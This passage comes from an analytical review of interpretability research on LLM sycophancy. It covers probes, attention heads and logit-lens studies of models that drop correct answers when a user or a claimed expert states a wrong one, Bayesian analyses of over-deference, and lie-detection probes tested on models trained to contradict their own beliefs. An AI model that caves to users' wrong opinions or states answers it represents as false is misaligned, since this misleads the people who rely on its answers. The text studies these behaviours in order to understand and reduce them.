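In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested cases in which a model changed its answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then asked again after an introduction from an expert, such as a data scientist with a PhD in mathematics from Berkeley, who believed that a particular answer was right. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the expert's answer and paired each with a version in which the expert named the model's original answer. The model agreed with the expert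 in both versions, so a probe could not succeed by detecting agreement.

A probe's AUROC is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen false answer as more likely to be false than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements transferred well between definitions, facts, logic and fiction. On the switched answers, their AUROC was only 0.62 in the chat version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.59 in an 8-billion-parameter one.

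If a model writes an answer while still representing it as false, a probe for falsehood should detect that, but these probes mostly didn't. One explanation is that the models had accepted the expert's answer and no longer represented it as false. Accepting a specialist's answer would be reasonable, and Llama-3.3-70B was also more likely to switch when it had been less confident of its first answer.

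Ying and colleagues interpret the result differently, calling the switched answers sycophantic lies. They found that a probe trained on all their datasets together, including the switched answers, performed well on every one. So the activations contain information that distinguishes an answer the model switched to from one it would have given anyway. But that information need not be a judgment that the new answer is false, since a person who has changed her mind can also remember her earlier view.

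In the models before chat training, the ordinary probes scored 0.74 on the switched answers. Ying and colleagues suggest that chat training moves the representation of sycophancy away from that of other falsehoods, which might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The probe scores also fit another explanation, that chat training made the models more willing to take a user's word.

Pandey tries to reconcile these low scores with the preprint's own results, in which probes trained on users' opinions transferred to plain statements with an AUROC of about 0.84 in three of four models. Pandey suggests that an ordinary trained probe picks up details specific to its task, whereas a difference of means captures only what the tasks share. This explanation is weak, because the preprint's successful probe was itself an ordinary trained one (a logistic regression, according to the appendix).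 Ying and colleagues also tested probes from earlier work, including Marks and Tegmark's difference of means, and these failed on the switched answers too.

Differences in what the two teams measured seem to explain more.

| | Pandey | Ying and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the user offers | "I believe the answer is …" | The same, plus expert credentials |
| Which cases count | All wrong opinions, mostly ones the model rejected | Only answers that the model changed |
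| Where the probe reads | End of the prompt, before the reply | The model's reply |

Pandey's probes detect that a user has said something wrong. Ying and colleagues asked whether the model represents *its own* answer as false after following an expert. A model could easily register the user's error without representing its own answer as false, just as a committee member might notice a mistake in the chair's argument, hear the rest of it, and vote for the proposal sincerely.

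*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) also found less overlap between truth and sycophancy. It studied conversations in which a model was challenged after answering correctly, and only 32 per cent of the top heads in a Gemma-3 model matched those for factual accuracy. Steering the model towards truthfulness made it more accurate but no less likely to give in. Pandey attributes the small overlap to differences in prompt format. But these conversations test capitulation more directly than Pandey's single prompts, which gave the model no earlier answer to abandon.

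### Agreeing with a right claim and with a wrong one

Another way to look for an error signal is to compare correct and incorrect agreement. A model's reply looks much the same whether it agrees with a user that 18 − 12 is 6 or that it is 5. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) asked in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* whether the model's activations differ between the two cases.

They controlled for ignorance more carefully than Pandey did. In the main experiments, they used only questions where the right answer was at least 2.7 times as probable as any other and the model answered correctly in at least 80 per cent of 50 attempts. They then computed one direction for genuine agreement and another for sycophantic agreement.

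In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. These layers distinguished agreement from disagreement but hardly distinguished correct claims from incorrect ones. The directions began to separate at around layer 10, and by layer 25 their cosine similarity was about 0.07. Steering along the sycophantic direction raised sycophantic agreement by 17 percentage points on average across layers, while genuine agreement and praise changed by about one point. So reducing one kind of agreement need not reduce the other.

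Without steering, the models almost never agreed with wrong claims on these questions, so the researchers must have written most of the sycophantic replies themselves and recorded the activations as the model processed them. The experiment therefore shows that a model can tell "18 − 12 = 5" from "18 − 12 = 6" when the sentence appears in its own turn, but not that it would still make the distinction if it had written the wrong answer itself under pressure.

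Vennemeyer and colleagues also tested the model on a set of common misconceptions, and it agreed with the false claims in about half of its replies. Steering still mainly affected the intended kind of agreement, but even much stronger steering changed sycophantic agreement by only 3 to 5 points. In this test, they did not check whether the model knew the right answers.

### From a signal to a belief

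Even a reliable error signal wouldn't be enough to show that a model privately disagrees, because it can mark an answer as wrong without identifying the right one. A person can be sure that Sydney isn't the capital of Australia without being able to name Canberra. Pandey's prompts require the model only to judge whether the user is correct, not to produce an alternative. A developer might use the signal to decide when to make the model check its answer, but the signal alone wouldn't restore the answer that the user had displaced.

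A probe may also read information that plays no part in the model's reply. The probe that Ying and colleagues trained on all their datasets is a likely example. When they steered the 8-billion-parameter Llama model along a general truth direction of this kind, it became slightly *less* inclined towards correct answers, while most of the narrower directions made it slightly more so. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture that a probe can read but the model does not use.

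Pandey's removal experiments are stronger in this respect, because they show that the signal affects replies in at least some models. But a signal can affect a model's reply without being the model's overall judgment, because the residual stream is a sum of many contributions. Suppose that what the model learned in training adds 3 points in favour of "no", and the user's statement adds 4 in favour of "yes". The model says yes, and removing the 3 points would make it say yes with more confidence. A researcher who found the 3 points and showed that they matter could conclude that the model really thinks the user is wrong, but it would be at least as accurate to say that the model weighed both considerations and gave more weight to the user's statement.

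One of Asch's subjects accepted the group's answer in roughly this way, even though his own still clearly looked right to him. So a model whose error signal persists while it agrees may have accepted the answer, or it may only be complying.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), a later paper by Levinstein and Herrmann, proposes four conditions for counting something inside a model as a representation of belief, and argues that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough on its own. Pandey's error signal meets some of these conditions better than others.

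| Condition | What it requires | How Pandey's error signal does |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It usually matches the facts | Fairly well on simple trivia, but poorly in the smallest model |
| Coherence | Its verdicts on related claims fit together | It separates right from wrong answers, but the prompts include no negations |
| Uniformity | It works in the same way across subjects | Doubtful, since ordinary truth probes did badly on switched answers |
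| Use | The model's behaviour depends on it | Yes in some Gemma and Llama models, unclear in Qwen3-8B |

Most of these conditions come in degrees, and not everyone accepts that a belief needs a single internal representation. Ren and colleagues rely on consistent answers instead, and found that larger models pass their consistency checks more often. This makes it more reasonable to say that larger models have beliefs, at least when nobody is pressuring them.

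The most direct way to check probes is to test them on models whose beliefs are already known. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tried this with 13 models trained to state the opposite of what they believed. The reasoning the models wrote before answering confirmed that their answers contradicted their beliefs. Two kinds of activation probe did much worse on these models than on models that were only instructed or given incentives to lie. A detector that read the reasoning still reached 82 per cent accuracy, averaged over lies and honest statements, partly because Cooney had chosen models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

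Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe. The sycophancy experiments provide weaker evidence for such claims, because nobody has independently established what those models believed when they agreed with the user.

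## Where a user's opinion enters the computation

Even a reliable error signal doesn't show whether the model ever computed the right answer. When a user asking for Australia's capital says "I believe it is Sydney", a model might compute "Canberra" and then discard it, which would look like compliance. Or it might never compute "Canberra", which would look more like acceptance, because the model would have no answer of its own to withhold. Several teams have traced how the answer forms, layer by layer, in models that end up agreeing with the user's wrong answer. Their results mostly fit the second description when the model is small and the user names an answer.

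### A preference that never forms

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven models of about 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. In one version, each question came after a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", which always named a wrong option. The models chose the user's answer 63.7 per cent of the time on average (the figure Batista and Griffiths cite), with individual models ranging from 46.6 to 95.1 per cent. These rates include questions that a model would have got wrong anyway, so they are not rates of capitulation.

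In other versions, the user first claimed to be anything from a rookie to a professor. This made almost no difference, with agreement varying by at most 4.4 percentage points within any one model.

To find out when the user's answer takes the lead, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to two of the models. At each layer the lens gives every option a raw score, called a logit. They converted the logits into a decision score between 0 and 1:

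decision score of an option = (its logit − lowest logit) / (highest logit − lowest logit)

Suppose the logits are 4 for A, 6 for B, 1 for C and 2 for D. Then A scores (4 − 1)/(6 − 1), or 0.6, and B scores 1. If A is right and the user named B, the user's answer scores highest at this layer and the right answer is a clear second.

In Llama-3.1-8B, neither answer had much of a lead in the first ten layers. Without an opinion in the prompt, the right answer pulled ahead between about layers 16 and 19. With an opinion, the user's answer pulled ahead in the same layers, and a strong preference for the right answer never formed. This fits poorly with the paper's title, which describes an override, because a later layer can only override a preference that already exists.

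The decision score measures only how the options compare. Logits of 0.4, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2 would give the same scores as the example above, so a faint preference can look as strong as a firm one. Wang and colleagues also used activation patching, and agreement rose or fell as they expected. But in Llama-3.1-8B they patched the last of 32 layers. Copying the activations there is close to copying the finished answer, so the experiment can't show where the opinion first had an effect.

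### Separating the opinion from the answer

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for where a user's opinion enters a model's computation. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on science, medicine and engineering questions from MMLU, keeping only those that a model answered correctly on its own but wrongly once a user named a wrong option. They compared three prompts.

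| Prompt | Label of the right answer (helium) | What the user says | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | D | No opinion | D |
| Opinion | D | "I believe the answer is (B)" | B (hydrogen) |
| Label-swapped | B | No opinion | B |

The third prompt is necessary because the first two differ in two ways. Only one contains an opinion, and the model is about to write a different letter in each. A layer that held only the coming letter would therefore seem to carry the opinion. The label-swapped prompt changes the letter without adding an opinion. If a layer matters in the opinion prompt but not in the label-swapped one, it must carry information about the opinion.

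Chen and colleagues took the activations at the last position of the plain prompt and copied them, one layer at a time, into each of the other two runs. They then measured how far the model moved back towards D. For example, the logit of D might be 4 above that of B in the plain run and 2 below it in the opinion run. If copying brings the difference to +1, the model has recovered 3 of the 6 points, for a score of 0.5.

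In the label-swapped run of Llama-3.1-8B, copying had almost no effect up to layer 16 and a large effect from layer 17, where the model retrieves its answer. In the opinion run, copying began to have an effect around layer 12. So for several layers, the last position already contains information that will change the answer, even though the logit lens still puts all four options near 25 per cent.

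A few attention heads in the earlier layers, which Chen and colleagues call opinion heads, carry much of this information. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the output of four of them with their output from the plain run reduced agreement from 100 to 13.5 per cent. In the other two models the opinion was spread over more heads, and replacing ten reduced agreement to 18.6 per cent in Mistral and 23.0 per cent in Gemma. Probes could easily read the user's answer from the output of these heads, but not the correct answer.

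Opinion heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's preferred option, not the answer itself. When Chen and colleagues took the output of a later head that retrieves the answer and moved it into an unrelated question, the first question's wrong answer became much more likely there. Moving an opinion head's output had only about a fifth of the effect, as we would expect if it meant something like "the one the user chose". Eight of the ten most important opinion heads were the same when the user described hydrogen without naming it, so the heads don't just copy the user's words.

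Thus, when a user states an opinion, the model appears to retrieve the answer the user suggested, using the same layers and attention heads it normally uses to retrieve answers.

Part of this mechanism exists before a model is trained on human approval. Chen and colleagues found seven of the top ten early heads in the version of Llama-3.1-8B that had only learned to predict text. In the chat version, the average effect of the strongest early heads was more than twice as large (0.116 against 0.051), while the answer-retrieving heads had hardly changed. Chat training evidently made the model more responsive to stated answers. Training on approval may be the reason, but chat training also teaches a model to follow instructions and use what its users say.

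### When the user argues for the answer

In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts in which a user argued for a wrong option with an appeal to logic, credibility or emotion. They instructed the four models to put accuracy before agreement, but the models still gave wrong answers in 34 to 63 per cent of cases on questions they had answered correctly without an appeal.

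In Llama-3-8B, a single head in layer 17 had by far the largest effect. It attends to one of the options and copies that option's identity to the position where the reply begins. When Sun and colleagues restored only this head's attention, leaving the information it could copy as it was in the persuaded run, the probability of the right answer rose by 42 points on average. Restoring the head's whole output raised it by 47 points. So the appeal worked mainly by changing which option the head attended to, and the right option's identity was still available to copy.

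This doesn't show that the model still represented the right option as correct, because all four options are in the prompt and a model whose belief had changed would also represent "Canberra" as one of them. Sun and colleagues also trained probes on the options' activations in persuaded runs. On new questions, the probes distinguished the right option from the one the user had argued for with 81 to 90 per cent accuracy. But they could have done this just by detecting which option the user had argued for, with no information about which was right. Testing them on the other two wrong options would help to settle this.

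Sun and colleagues found better evidence by training a small correction into the heads. In OLMo-2-7B, it raised accuracy under persuasion from 49 to 90 per cent on questions not used in training. This recovered about four fifths of the answers lost to persuasion. If the correction had only steered the model away from the user's option and left it to guess among the other three, it would have recovered about a third. Information that favours the right answer must therefore survive somewhere in that model. The gains in the other three models were much smaller and less conclusive.

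The same heads that deliver a wrong answer under persuasion also respond to good evidence, so they are not specialised for giving in. Sun and colleagues tested them on questions that the model could not answer from a short passage but could answer from a longer one. Copying the Llama head's output from the longer prompt into the shorter one produced the supported answer in 44.6 per cent of cases, more than for any other head in the model. The figures for the two Qwen3-4B heads were only 6.0 and 1.4 per cent, though both heads moved the model towards the supported answer.

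### Claimed authority and the idea of erasure

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, reached the opposite conclusion from Wang and colleagues about expertise. They gave three models questions from the US medical licensing exam, each followed by a hint that someone "thinks the answer is B". That person had one of four stated ranks, from first-year medical student to board-certified physician, and the hint suggested the same wrong answer at every rank.

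The student had almost no effect, while the physician reduced accuracy to 15 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, 29 per cent in Qwen3-8B and 34 per cent in Gemma-2-9B. The paper describes these as percentages of the questions that each model had answered correctly without a hint, but it compares them with a baseline of about 60 per cent, when the baseline on those questions would be 100 per cent by definition. The effect is large either way, since Llama abandoned 85 per cent of its correct answers if the description is right and about three quarters of them if the baseline is right.

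Joswin and colleagues offer three reasons for the disagreement. First, their ranks are real and carry social standing, whereas many of Wang and colleagues' descriptions mention only skills. Second, their experts comment on their own field, whereas Wang and colleagues paired expertise and questions at random, so a novice in statistics might give an opinion on quantum computing. Both reasons are plausible. The third is that models may discount credentials that users claim for themselves, but this fits less well with Wang and colleagues' results, in which models agreed more with a self-described expert than with one the prompt described in the third person.

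The position of the hint may matter too, since Wang and colleagues put the opinion before the question. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that moving an authority's claim from the start of the prompt to the end increased agreement in all five models it tested, by up to 9.9 points. Joswin and colleagues changed all of these things at once, so their results don't show which one made the models respond to rank. But Wang and colleagues clearly go too far when they conclude, from the similarity of activations across their three levels, that models don't represent expertise at all.

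Joswin and colleagues also argue that the physician's hint erases the right answer from the model. They trained probes to read the right answer from activations on prompts without a hint, then applied them to activations on prompts with one. On questions where Gemma-2-9B gave in to the hint, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90 per cent to about 5 per cent after layer 28. Because this is below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, they conclude that the hinted answer had displaced the right one.

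The drop shows that the probes were now reading the hinted answer, but the model may still have held a trace of the right one. A probe trained without hints probably learns to detect whichever letter the model is about to write, so it would miss a trace in a form it never learned to detect. Sun and colleagues' correction, trained on persuaded runs, used such a trace in at least one model.

The four teams' results also agree closely on where the change happens.

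| Team | Model | What happens | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | The user's answer pulls ahead | 16 to 19 |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | The model starts to retrieve an answer, with or without an opinion | 17 |
| Joswin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | The hinted answer overtakes the right one | 17 |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | The most important head copies an option | 17 |
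| Chen and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | The model starts to retrieve an answer, with or without an opinion | 28 |
| Joswin and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | The hinted answer overtakes the right one | 28 |

The supposed erasure happens exactly where the model would normally retrieve its answer. According to Chen and colleagues, the last position has almost no influence before that point on which relabelled option the model picks, so there is no finished answer to erase. A simpler reading is that the model retrieves the physician's answer instead of its own.

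"Erasure" also doesn't capture the difference between two of the written explanations that Joswin and colleagues reproduce. In one, Gemma-2-9B correctly works out that a diabetic patient's urine should be low in bicarbonate, then chooses the physician's option, which says it should be high. The model still has the relevant knowledge but answers against it. In the other, Qwen3-8B changes its medical reasoning to fit the hint. Without the hint, it treats a caramel smell as a sign of maple syrup urine disease, and with the hint, as a sign of a different disorder. The first looks more like compliance and the second more like acceptance. These examples are hand-picked, so they show that both happen but not how often.

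### Comparison with the error signal

These findings seem to conflict with Pandey's error signal because the two methods measure different things. Pandey compared prompts with wrong opinions to prompts with right ones. Both contain an opinion, so any signal that reflects only the user's preference cancels out in the subtraction. Chen and colleagues found the heads that carry the opinion by comparing prompts with and without one. They suggest that Pandey's heads reflect truthfulness instead.

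The models also had different tasks. Users in Pandey's study asked "Am I correct?", which requires the model to check the opinion, while users in Chen and colleagues' study asked for an answer, which a model can give without checking the opinion. An error signal might be strong in the first case and weak or missing in the second.

The logit lens could not have detected such a signal either, because in these experiments the researchers used it to score only the four option letters, and "the user is wrong" is not one of them. Between about layers 12 and 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, the lens does not detect the user's opinion, although patching shows that the opinion is already affecting the answer. The right answer might likewise be present in another form or at an earlier position in the text. When Wang and colleagues' curves show no strong preference for the right answer, we can conclude only that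 no such preference was ready for output at the position where the reply begins.

A model could therefore detect that the user is wrong without ever retrieving the right answer. This would fit everything Pandey measured, but it is a weaker claim than saying that models know the answer and agree anyway. A model can hide its answer, in the ordinary sense, only if it produces that answer somewhere, and for stated opinions the best evidence that it does is indirect.

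### Naming an answer and only doubting one

All the pressure described so far included a suggested answer. Chen and colleagues also tested pushback without one. They compared two replies to a model that had first answered correctly. In one version the user replied, "I don't think that's right. I believe the answer is (B)." In the other, the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and the model had to find a new answer by itself.

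In response to doubt, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 38.6 per cent of its right answers, Mistral-7B 10.7 per cent and Gemma-2-9B 0.8 per cent. Gemma provided only 12 usable cases, so the analysis of pushback uses the other two models.

When the user named an answer, eight of the ten most important early heads in Llama-3.1-8B were the same as in the original single-question prompts. When the user only expressed doubt, only four of the top ten were the same as when the user named an answer. Some of the others worked against the switch when the user named an answer but towards it when the user only expressed doubt. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* similarly found heads that attend more to the user's words of disagreement just before the model's second answer.

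Chen and colleagues then trained probes on the heads that mattered only under pushback. Several of these heads strongly encoded the right answer after the user expressed doubt. These heads also pushed the model towards a new answer, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads suppress the original one.

This is a reasonable inference, but they did not observe the suppression directly. Their measure is the difference between the logits of the old and new answers, so a head can change it by lowering the old answer's logit or by raising the new one's. The inference would be more convincing if they showed that these heads lower the logit of the right answer when nothing else changes.

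### Distortion of judgment and distortion of action

The effects of a stated opinion and of bare pushback resemble two of the kinds of yielding that Asch described. A stated opinion may act like distortion of judgment, in which the subject decides that the group is right. The opinion arrives before the model has settled on an answer, and the model then retrieves the user's answer in the normal way. Bare pushback may act more like distortion of action, in which the subject still has the right answer but gives another one. The right answer is present in the attention heads that help move the model away from it.

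The first half of the comparison holds up fairly well, with one important difference. Asch's subjects who distorted their judgment often still saw the right line clearly, so they had two answers to choose between, but researchers have not found a second answer competing in Llama-3.1-8B at the position where the reply begins. The model may be closer to Deutsch and Gerard's students who heard the others before making up their own minds.

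If so, answering first should help, as it helped the students who wrote down their judgments, but it doesn't seem to help these models. All three gave in more often when the user contradicted an answer they had already given than when the opinion came with the question, and in Llama-3.1-8B mostly the same heads were involved. The contradiction also puts more pressure on the model, since it includes the words "I don't think that's right". But an earlier answer is just more text for the model to process, and doesn't seem to act as a commitment as it did for people.

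The comparison between pushback and distortion of action is weaker. Someone who goes along with a group to avoid embarrassment repeats the group's answer, but a user who asks "Are you sure?" hasn't given an answer that the model could repeat to please him. The question is also some evidence of a mistake, because people tend to ask it when they think an answer is wrong. A student whose teacher asks it might sincerely conclude that her answer was wrong and choose another.

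She would also have to remember her first answer to avoid repeating it. The heads that encode the right answer under pushback may only be keeping track of the model's first answer for the same purpose. In every case that Chen and colleagues analysed, the right answer was also the model's first answer, which the user had doubted, so their probes could not distinguish the correct answer from the answer the user rejected.

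Repeating the experiment on questions that the model first gets wrong would distinguish the two explanations. If the heads then encode the model's mistaken first answer, they track what the user rejected, and the model may have been persuaded that it was wrong. If they encode the right answer, which the model has never stated, that would be much better evidence that the model knows the right answer while giving a different one.

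## Whether the model has been persuaded: agreement as the use of evidence

A model that drops a right answer when a user disagrees may be treating the disagreement as evidence, as a sensible person would treat a second opinion. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that this explains much of capitulation. They use "in-context updating" to mean any change a model makes to its answer because of information in the conversation, such as a document, a search result or a correction. Such changes are generally useful. In their view, a model capitulates when it gives a user's unsupported opinion too much weight in this process, and seeking approval is not the main cause. If they are right, the influence is what Deutsch and Gerard called informational, and the model has accepted the wrong answer instead of merely complying.

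### How far an opinion should move an answer

Bayes' rule shows how much weight an opinion deserves. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.80, B 0.10, and C and D 0.05 each. Suppose also that users name the right answer 60 per cent of the time and each wrong answer 13.3 per cent of the time. When a user says B, we multiply the model's probability for each option by the chance that a user would say B if that option were right.

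| Option | Probability before | Chance that a user says B if this option is right | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.133 | 0.107 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.600 | 0.060 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.133 | 0.007 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.133 | 0.007 | 0.04 |

The products add up to 0.18, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The opinion should more than triple the probability of B, but A is still the better answer, so a model that switches to B gives the user's opinion too much weight. If the model had started with probabilities of 0.50 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.10 each for C and D, the same opinion would raise B to 0.66, and switching would be correct.

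A user is 4.5 times as likely to say B when B is right as when A is right (0.60 / 0.133). The model should therefore switch only if it had considered A less than 4.5 times as likely as B. For a source that is right 90 per cent of the time, the ratio is 27, which would raise the probability of B from 0.10 to 0.75 in the first example. So the same switch can be a mistake after a user's remark but reasonable after reading a textbook, even if B is wrong both times. Shapira and colleagues therefore judge a change of answer by the support available to the model, not by whether the new answer is right. They use Bayes' rule as a standard and don't claim that models calculate this way.

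### The same claim from different sources

Shapira and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) on difficult multiple-choice questions that each model could answer correctly. They then added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model found most plausible.

The sentence attributed the answer to the user, a friend or stranger, an expert, a textbook, several independent sources, or a lookup tool that the model itself had called. Every kind of source changed some answers, but credible sources changed far more than the user did. Models followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20 to 50 to 90 per cent. The lookup tool was especially persuasive, but most models were nearly as likely to accept its result when a user merely reported it.

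In another test, the user and a more credible source endorsed different wrong answers in the same prompt. When models changed their answer, they chose the source's answer more often than the user's, in many cases by a large margin. This is hard to explain if they were mainly trying to please the user.

One result fits less well. The user's unsupported opinion moved models more than the same opinion from a friend or stranger.

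### When the user cannot see the answer

Shapira and colleagues also tested whether it matters who reads the answer. They told the models either that the user would see it and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. Both prompts included the user's wrong opinion, so the grader condition, like Deutsch and Gerard's partitions, kept the evidence while removing the audience.

The test would prove nothing if the models ignored the instructions, so the researchers added a second decision. In one version, a model could either take a guaranteed 0.4 points or earn 0.8 points if the user received its reply and nothing otherwise. The better choice depended on the audience, and the researchers confirmed that the models could use this information.

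The wrong opinion changed about as many answers in front of the grader as in front of the user. Nearly all of the shift would count as acceptance under the subtraction that Sowden and colleagues use for people.

But both sets of instructions stated that the user's approval would never affect the model's score, which removed much of the usual reason to please the user, even in the visible condition. In the debates between ten models, public and confidential decisions also rarely differed unless the background made agreement useful. The result shows that an audience alone makes little difference, but models might still respond to an audience whose approval they needed. They may also have learned a habit of agreeing from approval training, and now follow it whoever is reading.

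### Removing the weights behind deference

Shapira and colleagues altered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to find out whether deference and useful updating depend on the same parts of a model. They looked for the individual weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that made capitulation more likely.

They collected 512 replies in which each model had given in to a user. They estimated how setting each weight to zero would change the loss, a number that rises as a reply becomes less probable. The estimate is the weight times the slope of the loss, with the sign reversed. For a weight of 0.5 and a slope of −0.02, it is +0.01, so removing that weight should make the capitulating reply slightly less likely. The researchers protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers and instructions, then zeroed the 1,000 remaining weights with the highest estimates. None of the examples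 included an outside source.

On new questions with the same wording, the rate of giving in fell from 57.4 to 37.5 per cent for Llama and from 51.3 to 29.4 per cent for Qwen. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect. The altered models lost less than four points on every test of general ability.

They also responded less to reliable sources, including those correcting a mistake. The table shows how much each claim raised the log-odds of the answer it named.

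| Claim | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User names a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source names a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| User names the right answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Reliable source names the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

In Llama, the intervention reduced useful correction more than capitulation. The effect of a reliable source naming the right answer fell by 53 per cent, while the effect of a user naming a wrong one fell by 35 per cent. The result was better in Qwen, where these effects fell by 25 and 42 per cent respectively.

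The table also supports the claim that models give users too much weight. In the Bayesian example, the opinion should raise the log-odds of B by 1.5, the natural logarithm of 4.5. Llama's shift of 5.59 multiplies the odds by about 270, which would be appropriate for a user who was right 99 per cent of the time on four-option questions. Small models often give nearly all the probability to one answer, so these figures may exaggerate how far the model's judgment moved. Even so, Llama was not weighing the evidence carefully, because it gave a user's unsupported opinion almost as much weight as a reliable source.

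Shapira and colleagues then repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. This picked out 39 per cent of the same weights in Llama and 30 per cent in Qwen. For comparison, the overlap was 85 and 70 per cent when they repeated the original selection with new examples of capitulation, and about 1 per cent when they selected weights for factual recall. Deference and updating evidently share some weights, but far from all.

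It is less clear what the shared weights do. Both sets of prompts single out one option, and Chen and colleagues had found heads that seem to carry a pointer to the option a user prefers. The shared weights may help carry such a pointer whether or not there is any reason to trust it. The factual-recall questions contained no claims, so they can't rule this out. A better control would mention an option without endorsing it.

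### Measuring the extra weight of "I believe"

If models only weighed evidence, a user's opinion should count for about as much as the same opinion from someone equally well informed. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, use this idea to separate sycophancy from reasonable updating. They asked models to estimate probabilities in three tasks: predicting how a conversation would end, judging whether an action was moral, and judging whether it was acceptable in a particular country. They presented each question with no opinion, with a named third person's opinion, and with the user's opinion.

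Suppose a model's estimate is 50 per cent with no opinion in the prompt, 55 per cent after "Emma believes this will happen", and 65 per cent after "I believe this will happen". The rise from 50 to 55 is the response to someone's opinion, and the rise from 55 to 65 is the additional response when that opinion is the user's. In log-odds, the two rises are 0.20 and 0.42.

| Model | Shift due to a third person's opinion | Further shift when the opinion is the user's |
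|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The excess was statistically significant in all six models, but its size varied greatly. It would raise an estimate of 50 per cent to about 52 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and to 76 for the smallest Llama model.

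A named stranger is an imperfect baseline. Atwell and colleagues suggest that quoting only one side may hint that the user agrees with that side, in which case the subtraction understates sycophancy. The subtraction overstates sycophancy if the model reasonably assumes that the user knows more about the case than Emma does.

Atwell and colleagues also compared each estimate with what Bayes' rule implies from the model's other estimates, such as how likely the evidence would be if the outcome were true. The typical error was about 30 percentage points without any opinion, and the user's opinion increased it by only about one point on average. The opinion usually reduced the error when a model had not moved far enough. It increased the error when a model had already moved too far, because raising an estimate that is already too high must make it worse. The Bayesian target doesn't count the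 user's opinion as evidence, so this measure can't show how far the model should have moved in response to it.

They then trained Llama-3.2-1B in two ways to follow Bayes' rule more closely. BayesSFT trained it on 600 of its own most consistent estimates. BayesDPO used direct preference optimization, which showed the model pairs of answers and trained it to favour the more consistent one. Both significantly reduced the Bayesian error. The excess due to the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12 with BayesSFT and to 0.41 with BayesDPO.

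But the effect of a third person's opinion rose from −0.04 to 0.66 with BayesSFT and to 0.29 with BayesDPO. BayesSFT reduced the excess largely by making the model defer to third parties as well. When the researchers asked for each estimate five times, the total shift towards the user's opinion rose from 0.51 to 0.77 with BayesSFT and fell to 0.34 with BayesDPO. A model can therefore treat users and third parties almost alike and still defer heavily to both.

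Botas and colleagues don't need a stranger because they try to remove the evidence. They chose propositions about which a user is very unlikely to know anything the model doesn't, and discarded prompts that introduced new evidence. A user's confidence might still be some evidence on such questions, but it could hardly justify the large slopes they found in some models.

### Following advisers when the evidence is weak

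*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) tries to separate informational from normative influence by telling models exactly how accurate their evidence is. Nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, chose between two options in a legal, a medical and an investment task. Each received one private clue and the decisions of one to three advisers. The prompt described the clue and each adviser as equally accurate, and the stated accuracy was lowest in the legal task.

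The study then estimated how much weight the models gave to each source. A weight of 1 matches Bayes' rule, and a higher weight means the model moved too far. The last column shows how accurate the advisers would have had to be to justify the weight they were given.

| Task | Stated accuracy (%) | Weight of private clue | Weight of each adviser | Accuracy implied by the adviser's weight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
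| Legal | 55 | 0.81 | 1.55 | 58 |
| Medical | 66.7 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 61 |
| Investment | 70 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 65 |

The models generally became more confident as the evidence grew stronger, which the study interprets as informational influence. It calls the high weight in the legal task "normative-like" because the models relied too much on others when they were most uncertain.

The last column suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the models responded too little to the advisers' stated accuracy. They treated advisers as right about 58 to 65 per cent of the time, although the stated figures ranged from 55 to 70. This would make them trust weak advisers too much and strong ones too little, even without any tendency to conform. It doesn't explain why, in the legal task, the models trusted an adviser more than an equally accurate clue. But the subject changed along with the uncertainty,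 and a lawyer's opinion may sound more informative than "lack of direct evidence".

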